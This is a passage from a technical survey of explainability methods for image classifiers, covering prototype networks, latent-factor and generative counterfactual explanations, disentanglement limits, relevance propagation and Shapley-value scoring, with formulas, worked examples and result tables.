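On the cropped birds, ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 points of accuracy, with ResNet-152, and it gained accuracy with VGG-19. Cropping helped, however, as three individual ProtoPNets reached only 72.7% to 75.7% on full photographs. Chen and colleagues raised this to 80.8% by adding the three models' scores, which also triples the number of prototypical parts a reader might have to check. Nauta and colleagues did not tune PIP-Net for accuracy on Part-ImageNet, so its loss of six points may be larger than necessary.

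Recovering the accuracy can make a network's features worse at identifying the same part across classes. When Pardyl and colleagues fine-tuned ProtoQuant's underlying network with class labels, its accuracy on Part-ImageNet rose from 85.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct first results in the search for matching parts fell from 79.2% to 30.7%.

The other drawback is that these models can't explain a classifier already in use. If a hospital trains a ProtoPNet to replace its working classifier, the explanations apply only to the replacement. Using a frozen network reduces the work but doesn't remove this limitation. DisParQ keeps DINOv2 frozen but puts a new description and decoder between it and the final classifier, so its explanations apply only to the new system. The same is true of the concept bottleneck built on CLIP.

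*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original classifier's decisions unchanged. It rotates the activations in the classifier's last layer so that each number responds, as far as possible, to one visual concept, and applies the matching rotation to the weights. If the activations are (3, 4) and the weights for "fox" are (1, 2), the score is 3 + 8 = 11. One rotation turns the activations into (5, 0) and the weights into (2.2, 0.4), so the score is still 11 but comes entirely from the first activation.

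*ProDG* shows what that number stands for by using an image generator to produce pictures that make it high and the others low. It can therefore explain a classifier whose training images are confidential. An earlier method, EPIC, also works with an already trained classifier but takes its example patches from real photographs.

Borycki and colleagues argue that leaving the predictions unchanged ensures that the method stays faithful to the original decision process. But a random rotation would also leave the predictions unchanged, and its pictures could be meaningless. The guarantee covers the classifier's scores but not the choice of concepts, which depends on the rotation and on what the image generator can produce.

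## Describing an image by latent factors

Segments and parts are regions of an image, but many other properties that could decide a classification can't be outlined. Examples include a person's age, hair length, the thickness of a pen stroke, and the sepia tone that LIME couldn't isolate.

In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, then explained it with LIME and three other methods that mark relevant pixels. An 8 has closed loops where a 3 has open ones. But the pixels that would close the loops also change when the writer slants the digit or uses a thicker pen, so a relevance map that highlights them can't show which of these differences affected the classification. *Explaining in Style* (2021) adds that a map can show where an image would have to change, but not how.

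In a generative model, a single latent factor may control hair length, so a user can change that factor, generate a new portrait and check whether the classifier's output changes.

### How a variational autoencoder learns its factors

A common model for this purpose is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Like the auto-encoders described earlier, it has an encoder and a decoder, but the encoder doesn't give an image one exact code. For each factor i, it outputs a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ. During training, the model draws a random value from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from the values drawn. Training minimises

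reconstruction error + β · Σᵢ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distributions are from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Minimizing it keeps the codes of different images close together, so points between the codes of two real images usually also decode to plausible images.

The sum also penalizes factors for carrying information about the image. If the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for a factor on every image, the penalty is zero, but the factor carries no information about the image. If it outputs a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.1 for one portrait, the decoder gets a precise value and the penalty is 3.8. This lowers the total loss only if the factor reduces the reconstruction error by more than 3.8.

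β is 1 in the ordinary VAE and higher in the β-VAE. With β = 4, the penalty for the same factor is 15.2. The higher penalty tends to leave fewer factors in use and makes the images blurrier. In return, the β-VAE's designers hoped for disentanglement, in which each real property of the image, such as hair length, affects only one factor.

### Changing one factor and watching the score

Most explanations with latent factors follow the same procedure:

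1. Encode the image.
2. Decode the unchanged code and record the classifier's score for the result.
3. Change one factor in small steps, for example from −2 to 2, and leave the others alone.
4. Decode each new code and record its score.
5. Show the images in a strip with their scores.

Step 2 matters because the decoder never reproduces the image perfectly. Suppose the original photograph scores 0.95 for "fox", its reconstruction scores 0.80, and the version with one factor changed scores 0.55. Of the total drop of 0.40, 0.25 comes from changing the factor and 0.15 comes from the decoder.

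If the classifier's decision changes along the strip, the first image after the change is a counterfactual image, an altered version of the input that the classifier puts in a different class. The Naples group used a similar procedure to make its portraits with changing hair, after using relevance scores to choose which factors to vary.

Like a pixel dictionary, an ordinary VAE learns factors that reconstruct the images well, so it may have no factor for a small detail that the classifier relies on. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use the classifier when choosing factors.

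### Involving the classifier

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues divide the factors into a group a, which should influence the classifier's output Y, and a group b, which covers everything else about the image. They train the decoder g to maximise

I(a; Y) + λ · D(p(g(a, b)), p(X))

I(a; Y) is the mutual information between a and the output. It is 1 bit if the classifier outputs "yes" half the time and a fully determines the output, and zero if a makes no difference. D measures how closely the generated images match the distribution of real ones, and λ sets its weight. Without D, the factors could describe changes that never occur. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare this to telling a loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan.

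To decide how many factors each group needs, they start with every factor in b and add factors until the images stop improving. They then move factors one at a time from b to a until the influence on the classifier stops growing. For the 3s and 8s, this gave one factor in a and seven in b. Changing a's factor turned 3s into 8s and changed the classifier's answer, while changing b's factors altered slant and thickness but not the answer.

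They also explained a classifier of t-shirts, dresses and coats, with two factors in *a* and four in *b*. Randomizing a single factor in *a* made the classifier much less accurate, whereas randomizing one in *b* had almost no effect. Randomizing a factor is equivalent to hiding a segment, but the picture still shows a complete garment, with no painted patch. Like Explanation Maximization, the method is called black-box but isn't, because training requires the gradients of the classifier's class probabilities.

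One factor is enough to explain how a classifier tells 3s from 8s, because the digits differ almost only in whether their loops are closed. But a classifier of portraits may use beards, hair and make-up together. A single factor that changed all three would show the reader little more than a typical member of the other class.

StylEx, which a group at Google introduced in *Explaining in Style*, looks for many separate properties instead. It builds on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). Training a GAN Involves two networks: a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones, while the second network learns to tell them apart. A long list of "style coordinates" controls StyleGAN2's generator, and earlier researchers had noticed that each coordinate often controls a single visible property.

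StylEx uses the classifier C in two ways when training the generator. The generator receives the classifier's output for the original image x along with the image's code. The training loss also includes the term KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)], which is large when the classifier's output for the reconstruction x′ differs greatly from its output for the original. If the classifier relies on a tiny lesion, a reconstruction without the lesion increases this term, even if it looks right otherwise.

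A search called AttFind then picks the coordinates that most affect the classifier's score. To explain "dog", it takes images that the classifier doesn't label "dog", moves each coordinate both up and down, and records how the score for "dog" changes. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase, sets aside the images for which that change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. This way it can also find properties that affect the score for only some images.

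The researchers tested StylEx on 1,000 images per classifier and counted how often changing at most ten coordinates reversed the classifier's decision. They also ran the search on a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
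| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retina with or without macular oedema | 0.0% | 100% |

For faces, training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference, since an ordinary face generator already varies the properties that those classifiers use. For retinas it was necessary, because the generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy-looking retinas, and no change of coordinates could produce the disease. The figure for cats and dogs was low because the two differ in so many ways. With 40 coordinates instead of ten, 94% of the decisions changed.

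StylEx can also explain a single image by listing the coordinates that most affect its classification, or by combining several. For one leaf that the classifier labelled sick, three changes each had a small effect but together reversed the decision, which a ranking of single factors would not have shown.

A third approach uses invertible networks, in which every step can be reversed exactly. A typical layer splits its input into two halves, u and v, and outputs u and v + m(u), where m can be any neural network. Subtracting m(u) recovers v. For example, if u = 3, v = 5 and m(u) = u², the layer outputs 3 and 14, and 14 − 9 gives back 5. A stack of such layers encodes and decodes an image without loss, so decoding an unchanged code gives back the original image and the same classifier score. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual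 Explainers*, list Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals as a method that uses an invertible model to keep altered images close to real ones.

A researcher can also build the classifier on an invertible network, so that the altered images come from the classifier rather than a separate generator. The Two4Two user study later tested whether such images help people. As with ProtoPNet, the explanations apply only to a classifier built that way. The code also has as many numbers as the image, which is 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A single number rarely means anything, so researchers have to move along directions that combine many of them.

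### Testing counterfactuals on known factors

With photographs, it is hard to tell whether a counterfactual image changed the right property, because nobody knows for certain which properties the classifier uses. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues used an artificial dataset called Square, in which every image has exactly four factors: the brightness of a small square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The classifier has to judge the square's brightness, but in the training images the background's brightness nearly always matches the class. The background also covers far more pixels, so the classifier learns to rely on it, and a good explanation should reveal this.

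The researchers object to the usual definition of a counterfactual as the smallest realistic change that reverses the decision, because that change may be a faint mixture of unrelated pixels that exploits a quirk of one network. Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), adjusts the image step by step to lower the class score, with four safeguards. It passes each step through a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by repeatedly removing some of the noise. It also uses a smoothed copy of the classifier to guide the adjustments, restores the original pixels wherever the change is unimportant, and blocks changes that an earlier counterfactual already made.

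Because the factors are known, one can list how much each of them changed. Calling this list Δ, the researchers define

sparsity = 1 − (average of the other changes) / (largest change)

If the four changes are 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0, sparsity is 1 − 0.033/0.8, or 0.96. Diversity is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the lists of changes for two counterfactuals of the same image. It equals 1 if one counterfactual changes only the square and the other changes only the background.

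Their most practical measure is gain, the share of the classifier's errors that retraining with counterfactuals removes. A simulated user who knows the true property checks each counterfactual. If the classifier changed its answer although the true property stayed the same, the counterfactual goes into the training set with the original label. The classifier is then retrained and tested on images without the misleading background. Raising accuracy from 60% to 80% halves the errors, so the gain is 50%.

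| Method on Square | Decisions reversed | Also reversed in a copy of the classifier | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 1.6% | −3.3% |
| SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 95.5% | 93.4% |

The third column covers only the reversed decisions and shows the results of testing them on a second network trained to imitate the classifier, since a change that exploits a quirk of one network usually fails on another. All three older methods also use diffusion models, so a realistic image generator was not enough to reveal the background.

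Ablation tests removed one of SCE's safeguards at a time. Without smoothing, only 2% of the decisions changed. Without the diffusion model, gain fell to 32.8%. Without the block on repeated changes, diversity fell to 7.4% but gain was still 89.9%, so showing the user several different counterfactuals contributed little to the repair.

On portraits, SCE found two ways to make a classifier stop predicting blond hair, one by changing the hair's colour and the other by altering features that make a face look male or female. The second shows that the classifier uses these features as a shortcut. But SCE keeps its counterfactuals distinct by blocking regions of the image, so it can't separate properties that cover the same pixels, such as age and skin tone.

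### Editing a foundation model's code

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, removed this restriction in January by changing an image's code instead of its pixels. Their method, DiDAE, takes the code from a foundation model, a network such as CLIP that its developers trained on a very large and general collection. They leave the foundation model unchanged and train a diffusion model to decode its codes. A dictionary of directions v₁, v₂, … then breaks a code z into amounts c₁, c₂, …, and an edit changes one amount:

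z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ) vₖ

The directions can come from labelled images, from singular value decomposition (SVD) or, in the later version, from a sparse autoencoder. SVD finds the directions in which the codes vary most.

To explain a classifier, DiDAE first fits a linear formula w · z that approximates the classifier's score. The January version then moved the code along vₖ by −2(w · z)/(w · vₖ), which reverses the sign of w · z. If w · z is 3 and w · vₖ is 1, the code moves by −6 and w · z becomes −3. If w · vₖ is only 0.1, the code has to move by −60, which probably takes it far from the code of any real image.

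In October, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) replaced this rule with one that moves the amount cₖ only to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images. This keeps each amount within a realistic range, but the combination of amounts may still be unrealistic.

The October paper compares DiDAE with SCE on Square, on portraits with and without blond hair, and on tissue slides with and without tumours. In the training images, blond hair was correlated with being female, and tumours were correlated with a particular hospital.

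| Images | SCE: gain | DiDAE: gain | SCE: images per second | DiDAE: images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 90.6% | 77.0% | 0.02 | 47.8 |
| Blond hair | 23.4% | 35.5% | 0.02 | 14.3 |
| Tumours | 22.2% | 35.0% | 0.02 | 0.35 |

DiDAE did worse than SCE on Square, where the square and background occupy separate regions, which suits SCE's blocking. It did better on portraits, where the relevant properties overlap. Its advantage on tumours is less certain because its result there varied by about 10 points between runs. SCE is slow and was run only once on the portraits and once on the slides. DiDAE's speed excludes the time needed to train the decoder once for each kind of image.

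SCE reversed more decisions on portraits than DiDAE did, and its reversals also worked more often on a copy of the classifier, but it repaired the classifier less. Bender, Kunz and colleagues attribute this to masks and textures that SCE added to the faces, which affected both the classifier and its copy without showing anything meaningful. If they are right, testing counterfactuals on a copy of the classifier doesn't reliably detect meaningless changes.

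To reproduce a particular photograph, DiDAE's decoder needs both the foundation model's code and a second code, which stores what the first leaves out, such as pose, layout and texture. DiDAE never edits the second code, so if a classifier relied on a detail of texture recorded only there, no DiDAE counterfactual would show it.

### Why factors come out mixed

Bender and Morik applied SVD to Square and found one direction for the square's brightness and another for the background's, but the two directions for position mixed horizontal and vertical movement. Bender and Morik point out that this problem has no unique solution, because two diagonal axes describe a position as well as a horizontal and a vertical one.

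Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this difficulty is general. Suppose a model generates portraits from two independent factors, z₁ for hair length and z₂ for age, each with a standard normal distribution. Define two new factors:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ are also independent, with standard normal distributions, and they determine z₁ and z₂. A decoder that starts from u₁ and u₂ can therefore generate the same portraits with the same probabilities. But raising u₁ by 1 raises both hair length and age by 0.71. It is impossible to tell from unlabelled portraits alone, however many there are, which of the two models has the "right" factors.

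According to the theorem, any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density has infinitely many such remixings in which every new factor depends on every old one. An algorithm given only images can't rule them out. It needs additional assumptions about both the model and the data that happen to favour the factors people would choose.

The theorem leaves open whether existing methods make suitable assumptions in practice. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using the β-VAE and five related methods on seven collections of images with known factors. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels. There is also no agreed measure of success, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled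 Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that which models count as disentangled can depend on the measure used.

Involving the classifier helps with only part of this problem. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method, which they describe as disentanglement guided by the classifier's probabilities, separates the factors that matter to the classifier from those that don't. But if two factors both matter, one can mix them, as in the portrait example, without changing either term of the objective. StylEx relies on StyleGAN2's tendency to give properties their own coordinates, but nobody has proved that it will do this for a new kind of image.

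Labels provide the missing information, but the factors may still be poorly separated. Bender, Kunz and colleagues had a person judge each of DiDAE's directions once, as relevant or misleading, instead of judging every image. On Square, this worked as well as judging the images separately (a gain of 80.1% compared with 79.2%). On portraits, it lowered the gain from 32.7% to 20.9%, which they attribute to less cleanly separated directions.

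Mixing is easy to see when the hair grows and the face ages in the same strip. It is harder to notice when a factor changes different features in different images, such as enlarging one cat's pupils and shortening another cat's ears. A reader who sees only the first cat's strip would name the factor "pupil size".

The Google group tested whether people agree on what a factor does by asking them to describe, in one to four words, what changed when StylEx varied a coordinate. For the most important coordinate of the age classifier, everyone mentioned glasses. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates tested, all the descriptions shared a word. This was true of fewer than half the coordinates chosen by an older method. The researchers ran this test only on faces, cats and dogs because most people know how to describe them. For leaves and retinas, the researchers themselves judged that the changes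 matched known signs of disease.

The names that software gives to directions can mislead. In one of DiDAE's dictionaries, software named one direction "bin" and another "travelling", but both changed the body of a railway carriage.

### The generator or the classifier

Even a clean, well-named factor may reflect biases in the generator. The retina generator that produced only healthy eyes is an extreme case. A reader who didn't know this might have concluded that no visible change could affect the classifier.

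Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another. They tested a GAN that alters medical images classified as healthy so that the classifier labels them diseased. It reversed the decision for most of the brain scans. But the altered scans were much more alike than the originals, because the GAN had turned them all into nearly the same picture. That picture is an example of what the classifier accepts as a tumour, but it gives almost no information about any one patient's scan.

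Their alternative, which uses no generator, starts with a scan that the classifier labels healthy. It finds the most similar scan with a positive result and a small set of pixels responsible for that result. It then gradually shifts the brightness of a rectangle in the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels, enlarging the rectangle if necessary, until the classifier's decision changes. When only small changes were allowed, this succeeded for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs, more than with the GAN or a diffusion model. When larger changes were allowed on the skin photographs, the two generators succeeded more often.

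This shows something about the classifier, since no other trained model contributes to the picture. But a patch of altered brightness may not resemble anything in a real brain, and the classifier's response to it may not explain its response to real scans. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to audit the classifier, not to simulate disease. Their method also goes back to using regions of the image, so it can't show the effect of age, pose or overall tint.

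By contrast, the method He and Gori (2026) introduced in August in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* doesn't use a classifier, because they worry that a classifier's biases distort the counterfactuals. It takes two collections of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and learns to split each image's code into a part c that both collections share and a part s that is specific to its collection. To add a tumour to a healthy scan, it combines the healthy scan's c with the s of a scan that has a tumour.

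Two additional networks enforce the split. One predicts from c which collection an image came from, the other predicts s from c, and the model is trained to make both predictions fail. A separate classifier assigned 93.9% of the swapped images to the intended class when both networks were used, but only 53.5% when neither was. In a comparison with diffusion methods, He and Gori's final version reversed 95.3% of the classifier's decisions when adding tumours and 91.4% when removing them, and took a quarter of a second per image. The most successful older method, ACE, reached 97.7% and 89.5% and took 21 seconds per image. He and Gori acknowledge that their factors are also not identifiable without strong assumptions.

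These pictures explain how two collections differ, which isn't the same as explaining a classifier. Suppose one network recognises tumours by their texture and another by a scanner setting the hospital used for its cancer patients. If the specific part includes both the texture and the setting, the swap would change both features and reverse both networks' decisions, so the two networks would get identical explanations. Somebody checking a classifier most needs to see the biases that He and Gori want to keep out of the pictures.

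Another approach is to keep the generator and check the images it produces. When DiDAE searches a large dictionary for the directions a classifier uses, it counts an edit only if the real classifier changes its decision on the finished image. It also encodes that image again to confirm that the encoding moved by the intended amount in the intended direction. Bender, Kunz and colleagues tested this on a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats that they had deliberately trained to rely on jets of water. According to the linear formula, edits along the water-jet direction should have reversed 444 decisions, but only 92 passed both checks. A direction that the software had named "hertfordshire" would have ranked second without the checks, with 309 predicted reversals, but only 4 passed.

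The same search on an ordinary classifier of freight and passenger cars found a previously unreported shortcut, a view along railway tracks. Retraining on the counterfactuals raised the average accuracy over four groups of test images from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is weak evidence that retraining fixed the problem, because one group contained only 28 photographs, and one more correct answer there would have raised the average by 0.9 points.

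The checks also don't show which visible change mattered. Many of the edits for "tracks" rearranged the whole scene instead of adding rails, and some left no railway car in the picture. The classifier labelled the empty track a freight car. That is a flaw in the classifier, but the pictures don't show whether the rails, the camera angle or something else the decoder changed along with them caused it.

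## Scoring how much each feature contributed

Explaining a decision with latent factors or segments requires working out how much each one mattered. LIME scores segments by fitting a surrogate model, and Explanation Maximization scores atoms by searching for weights. In 2022, Apicella and colleagues proposed one procedure for every kind of feature that a decoder can turn back into an image. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which normally divides a class score among the pixels, and continues back through the decoder to divide the score among the features that produced those pixels.

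### Putting the decoder in front of the classifier

The procedure needs a classifier f, an encoder E and a decoder D. For an image x:

1. Encode the image to get its code, h = E(x).
2. Decode the code and record what is missing, r = x − D(h). This is the residual.
3. Join the decoder to the classifier, so that the combined network computes f(D(h) + r).
4. Feed h to the combined network. Its output equals the classifier's output for the original photograph.
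5. Propagate relevance from the class score back through the classifier and the decoder, until each number in h has a share.

Without the residual, the procedure would explain the score of the reconstruction, which can differ from that of the photograph.

The published algorithm defines the residual r as a function of the code h. If this were implemented literally, D(h) + r would equal x for every code, and no relevance could reach h. The implementation avoids this by calculating r once and storing it as a constant in an extra layer. Because this constant isn't a feature, no feature gets credit for what the residual contains. If the decoder smooths away a small lesion that the classifier relies on, the lesion is in the residual and the explanation omits it.

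Apicella and colleagues tested three versions:

- **Flat segments.** The decoder is a single layer whose weights are the segments v₁, …, v_m, and the code is a list of ones. Adding up the segments gives the photograph exactly, so the residual is zero.
- **Hierarchical segments.** The decoder has a layer for each level of detail, which connects every segment to the smaller segments inside it. The last layer supplies the pixels. The explanation shows the most relevant large segment, then the most relevant piece of that segment, and so on.
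- **Latent factors.** The decoder comes from a β-VAE with ten factors, and the residual contains whatever it fails to reproduce.

The hierarchical version can also show which parts of a relevant segment mattered most. In an example from *Explanations in terms of Hierarchically organised Middle Level Features* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2021), the most relevant large segment for "bald eagle" was the head, and within it the plumage and beak mattered most. For "flamingo", the most relevant segment was the body, followed by the sky, which suggests that the classifier may have used the background.

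A 2020 version by Apicella and colleagues also handled dictionary atoms. They tested it on a small network that recognised facial expressions with 94% accuracy. For "surprise", the highest-scoring atoms showed details such as the open mouth and the eyes. To score highly, an atom must also affect the classifier's score, which corrects a weakness of Explanation Maximization, where an atom could get a large weight just by covering much of the picture. However, the method needs access to the classifier's internals.

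### Why segment scores only repackage the pixel map

The simplest propagation rule shows what these scores mean. Gradient times input gives feature i the relevance

R_i = h_i · ∂f/∂h_i

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the score changes as h_i changes. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the basic form of LRP reduces to this formula in networks built from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU.

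For segments, every h_i is 1. Raising h_i slightly brightens each pixel of segment i in proportion to its value x_j, so by the chain rule

R_i = Σ x_j · ∂f/∂x_j, summed over the pixels j in segment i.

Each term is the relevance that the same rule gives to a single pixel, so a segment's score is the sum of its pixels' relevances. The decoder only determines the segment's boundaries. If an ear has four pixels with relevances of 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the ear scores 0.5.

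The same result holds for any rule that passes on all of a pixel's relevance, not only gradient times input, because each pixel takes its value from exactly one segment and that segment must receive all of the pixel's relevance. In a hierarchy, the score of a head is likewise the sum of the scores of its pieces. LIME's scores don't add up this way, as the example of the head cut into quarters showed. Here they add up because each score is computed as a sum, so this isn't evidence that the scores are right.

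Any fault in the pixel map therefore carries over to the segments. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a serious fault in several popular propagation rules, including the α-β rule that Apicella and colleagues used. This rule treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives the positive ones more weight. In its simplest setting, it ignores the negative ones. Each layer then passes relevance back by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices pushes almost any starting values towards the same pattern. As a result, the pixel map hardly depends on which class it is supposed to explain.

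With VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph were almost identical. Over 200 ImageNet photographs, the faulty rules produced maps for the correct class and a random class with a similarity close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. Apicella and colleagues also explained VGG-16, so their segment scores may share this fault. If so, their method would highlight much the same segments whether it was explaining "cat" or "dog".

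### XRAI and the case for pooling

Adding up pixel scores can still be useful. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, do it openly, and their reason is that sums are more reliable than single pixels. They start from integrated gradients, a method that fades the image in from a blank baseline x′ and averages the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

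The scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output for the image and for the baseline. To test the scores of individual pixels, the researchers designed functions of two pixels that peak when both have a brightness of 127. Both pixels matter equally at the peak, yet integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of zero, although the two scores always added up to 1.

XRAI works as follows:

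1. It computes integrated gradients twice, with a black and a white baseline. With black alone, black pixels always score zero, so the middle of a black beetle disappears from the map.
2. It segments the image six times, from fine to coarse, and widens each segment by five pixels to include its edges.
3. It picks the segment with the highest total relevance per unit of area, then repeats this with the remaining segments until they cover the image.

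To evaluate the ranking, Kapishnikov and colleagues completely blurred a photograph, then sharpened it gradually, starting with the areas ranked most relevant. They plotted the classifier's score against the amount of information in the picture, which they estimated from the size of the compressed file. The table shows the area under this curve, where higher is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Inception |
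|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.601 |
| Random pixels | 0.445 | 0.278 |

Pooling greatly improved integrated gradients, but XRAI only roughly matched Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse. The test also favours compact regions because it measures information by compressed file size, and scattered sharp dots compress badly, so they count as more information. The researchers chose file size because they thought measuring by area would unfairly penalise coherent regions.

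### Latent factors near zero

With latent factors, the decoder does more than add up pixels, and it becomes important what a value of zero means. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that gradient times input is a first-order approximation with a baseline of zero, so it estimates how much the score would drop if the feature's value were zero. Setting a segment to zero removes it, but for a factor in a VAE, zero is the centre of the distribution towards which training pulls the codes, so a hair-length factor of zero might mean medium-length hair.

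Suppose two factors have values of 0.1 and 2, and the score's gradients with respect to them are 5 and 0.2. Their relevances are 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so they look about equally important. But if the gradients stay the same, raising the first factor by 0.5 raises the score by 2.5, while raising the second by 0.5 raises it by only 0.1. If the first factor's value were 0.02, its relevance would fall to 0.1 and it would rank below the second, although the classifier would be just as sensitive to it.

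The explanation for a portrait with medium-length hair could therefore omit hair, even if slightly longer hair would reverse the decision. The α-β rule has the same problem because it distributes relevance in proportion to each input's contribution, and an input of zero contributes nothing.

The score is a valid measure of how much this portrait's departure from the centre contributed to the decision, but it is a poor guide to what would change the decision. Apicella and colleagues used it as such a guide when they chose which two factors to vary in their portraits. StylEx avoids the problem by moving every coordinate and recording the effect.

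### The comparison with LIME

Apicella and colleagues tested their framework on VGG-16, using 100 photographs from STL-10, a collection of animals and vehicles, and 50 from the Aberdeen collection of faces. For the faces, they retrained the network to distinguish male from female. They replaced segments with random noise, the most relevant first, and computed the area over the perturbation curve:

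AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0 to L, averaged over the images.

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and a higher AOPC is better. If a score of 0.9 falls to 0.5, 0.2 and then 0.1, the differences from the original score are 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, and their average, the AOPC, is 0.475.

| Method | STL-10 | Aberdeen |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| Flat segments | 0.598 | 0.571 |
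| Hierarchical segments | 0.732 | 0.661 |

The latent factors scored 0.595. The paper reports this score with the STL-10 results, although the researchers trained and tested the VAE on the Aberdeen faces. They warn against comparing this score with the others, because noise in a latent factor can alter the whole picture, whereas noise in a segment alters one region.

The new methods' AOPC scores are at least fourteen times LIME's on STL-10 and forty times on the faces, yet the paper's conclusion describes the results as "comparable performances to LIME". That cautious wording may be more accurate than the table. According to the formula, LIME's AOPC of 0.042 means that replacing its segments lowered the class score by only about four percentage points on average. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Knab and colleagues, who found that removing the segments LIME highlighted changed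 the decision for between 33 and 72 of 100 images.

In 2020, Apicella and colleagues suggested that a poorly fitted surrogate might explain some of LIME's bad results. Pihlgren and Främling found that using too few random masks has this effect. The comparison is weak evidence that propagation is better than LIME until somebody repeats it with a well-tuned LIME.

The flat and hierarchical versions both add up relevance from the same classifier, so the hierarchy can't provide new information about what the classifier uses. The improvement from 0.598 to 0.732 must come from the segments' boundaries and the order of removal.

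### Two ears and three answers

The choice of unit can change a feature's contribution score even when nobody disputes how the classifier behaves. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least one of the fox's ears is visible and 0 otherwise. Its output is min(1, h₁ + h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are 1 for a visible ear and 0 for a hidden one. Both ears are visible in the photograph.

| Way of scoring | Left ear | Right ear | "Ears" as one unit |
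|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hide one unit and record the drop | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Gradient times input fails here because fading the ears slightly leaves the score at 1, so each ear gets a contribution of zero. Pooling the two contributions doesn't help, since their sum is also zero. Hiding one ear at a time also makes the ears seem irrelevant, even though hiding both shows that the score depends entirely on them.

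The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, define it as a player's average contribution over every order in which the players could join. If the left ear appears first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and the right ear adds nothing. In the other order, the right ear gets the 1. Each ear therefore averages 0.5. For n features, the formula is

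φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the classifier's score when only the features in S are visible. As with LIME, someone has to choose what replaces the hidden features.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, list four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination:

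- The values add up to the difference between the score for the whole image and the score for the blank one.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.
- Features that contribute equally to every set get equal values.
- A feature that never changes the score gets zero.

These properties make the division fair, but not necessarily informative. In the earlier example of a head cut in two, the classifier needed both halves, and the Shapley value of each half is also 0.5. A reader who sees two scores of 0.5 can't tell whether either feature would be enough on its own or both are needed.

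Adding up Shapley values afterwards doesn't solve the problem of units either. *groupShapley* (2021) points out that the sum of the features' values need not equal the value the group would get as a single player. Suppose a visible muzzle is also enough for a score of 1. If the two ears and the muzzle are separate players, each gets 1/3, so the ears total 2/3. If the ears are a single player, they get 1/2 and the muzzle gets 1/2.

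### Regions arranged in a tree

Exact Shapley values require the classifier's score for every possible set of features, which is impractical for more than a few dozen segments. Grouping regions into a tree reduces the computation. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) divides an image into quarters, computes Shapley values for the four, and then divides further.

Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, use a tree in which every region splits into two. To score a feature i, they apply a rule that goes back to the game theorist Guillermo Owen:

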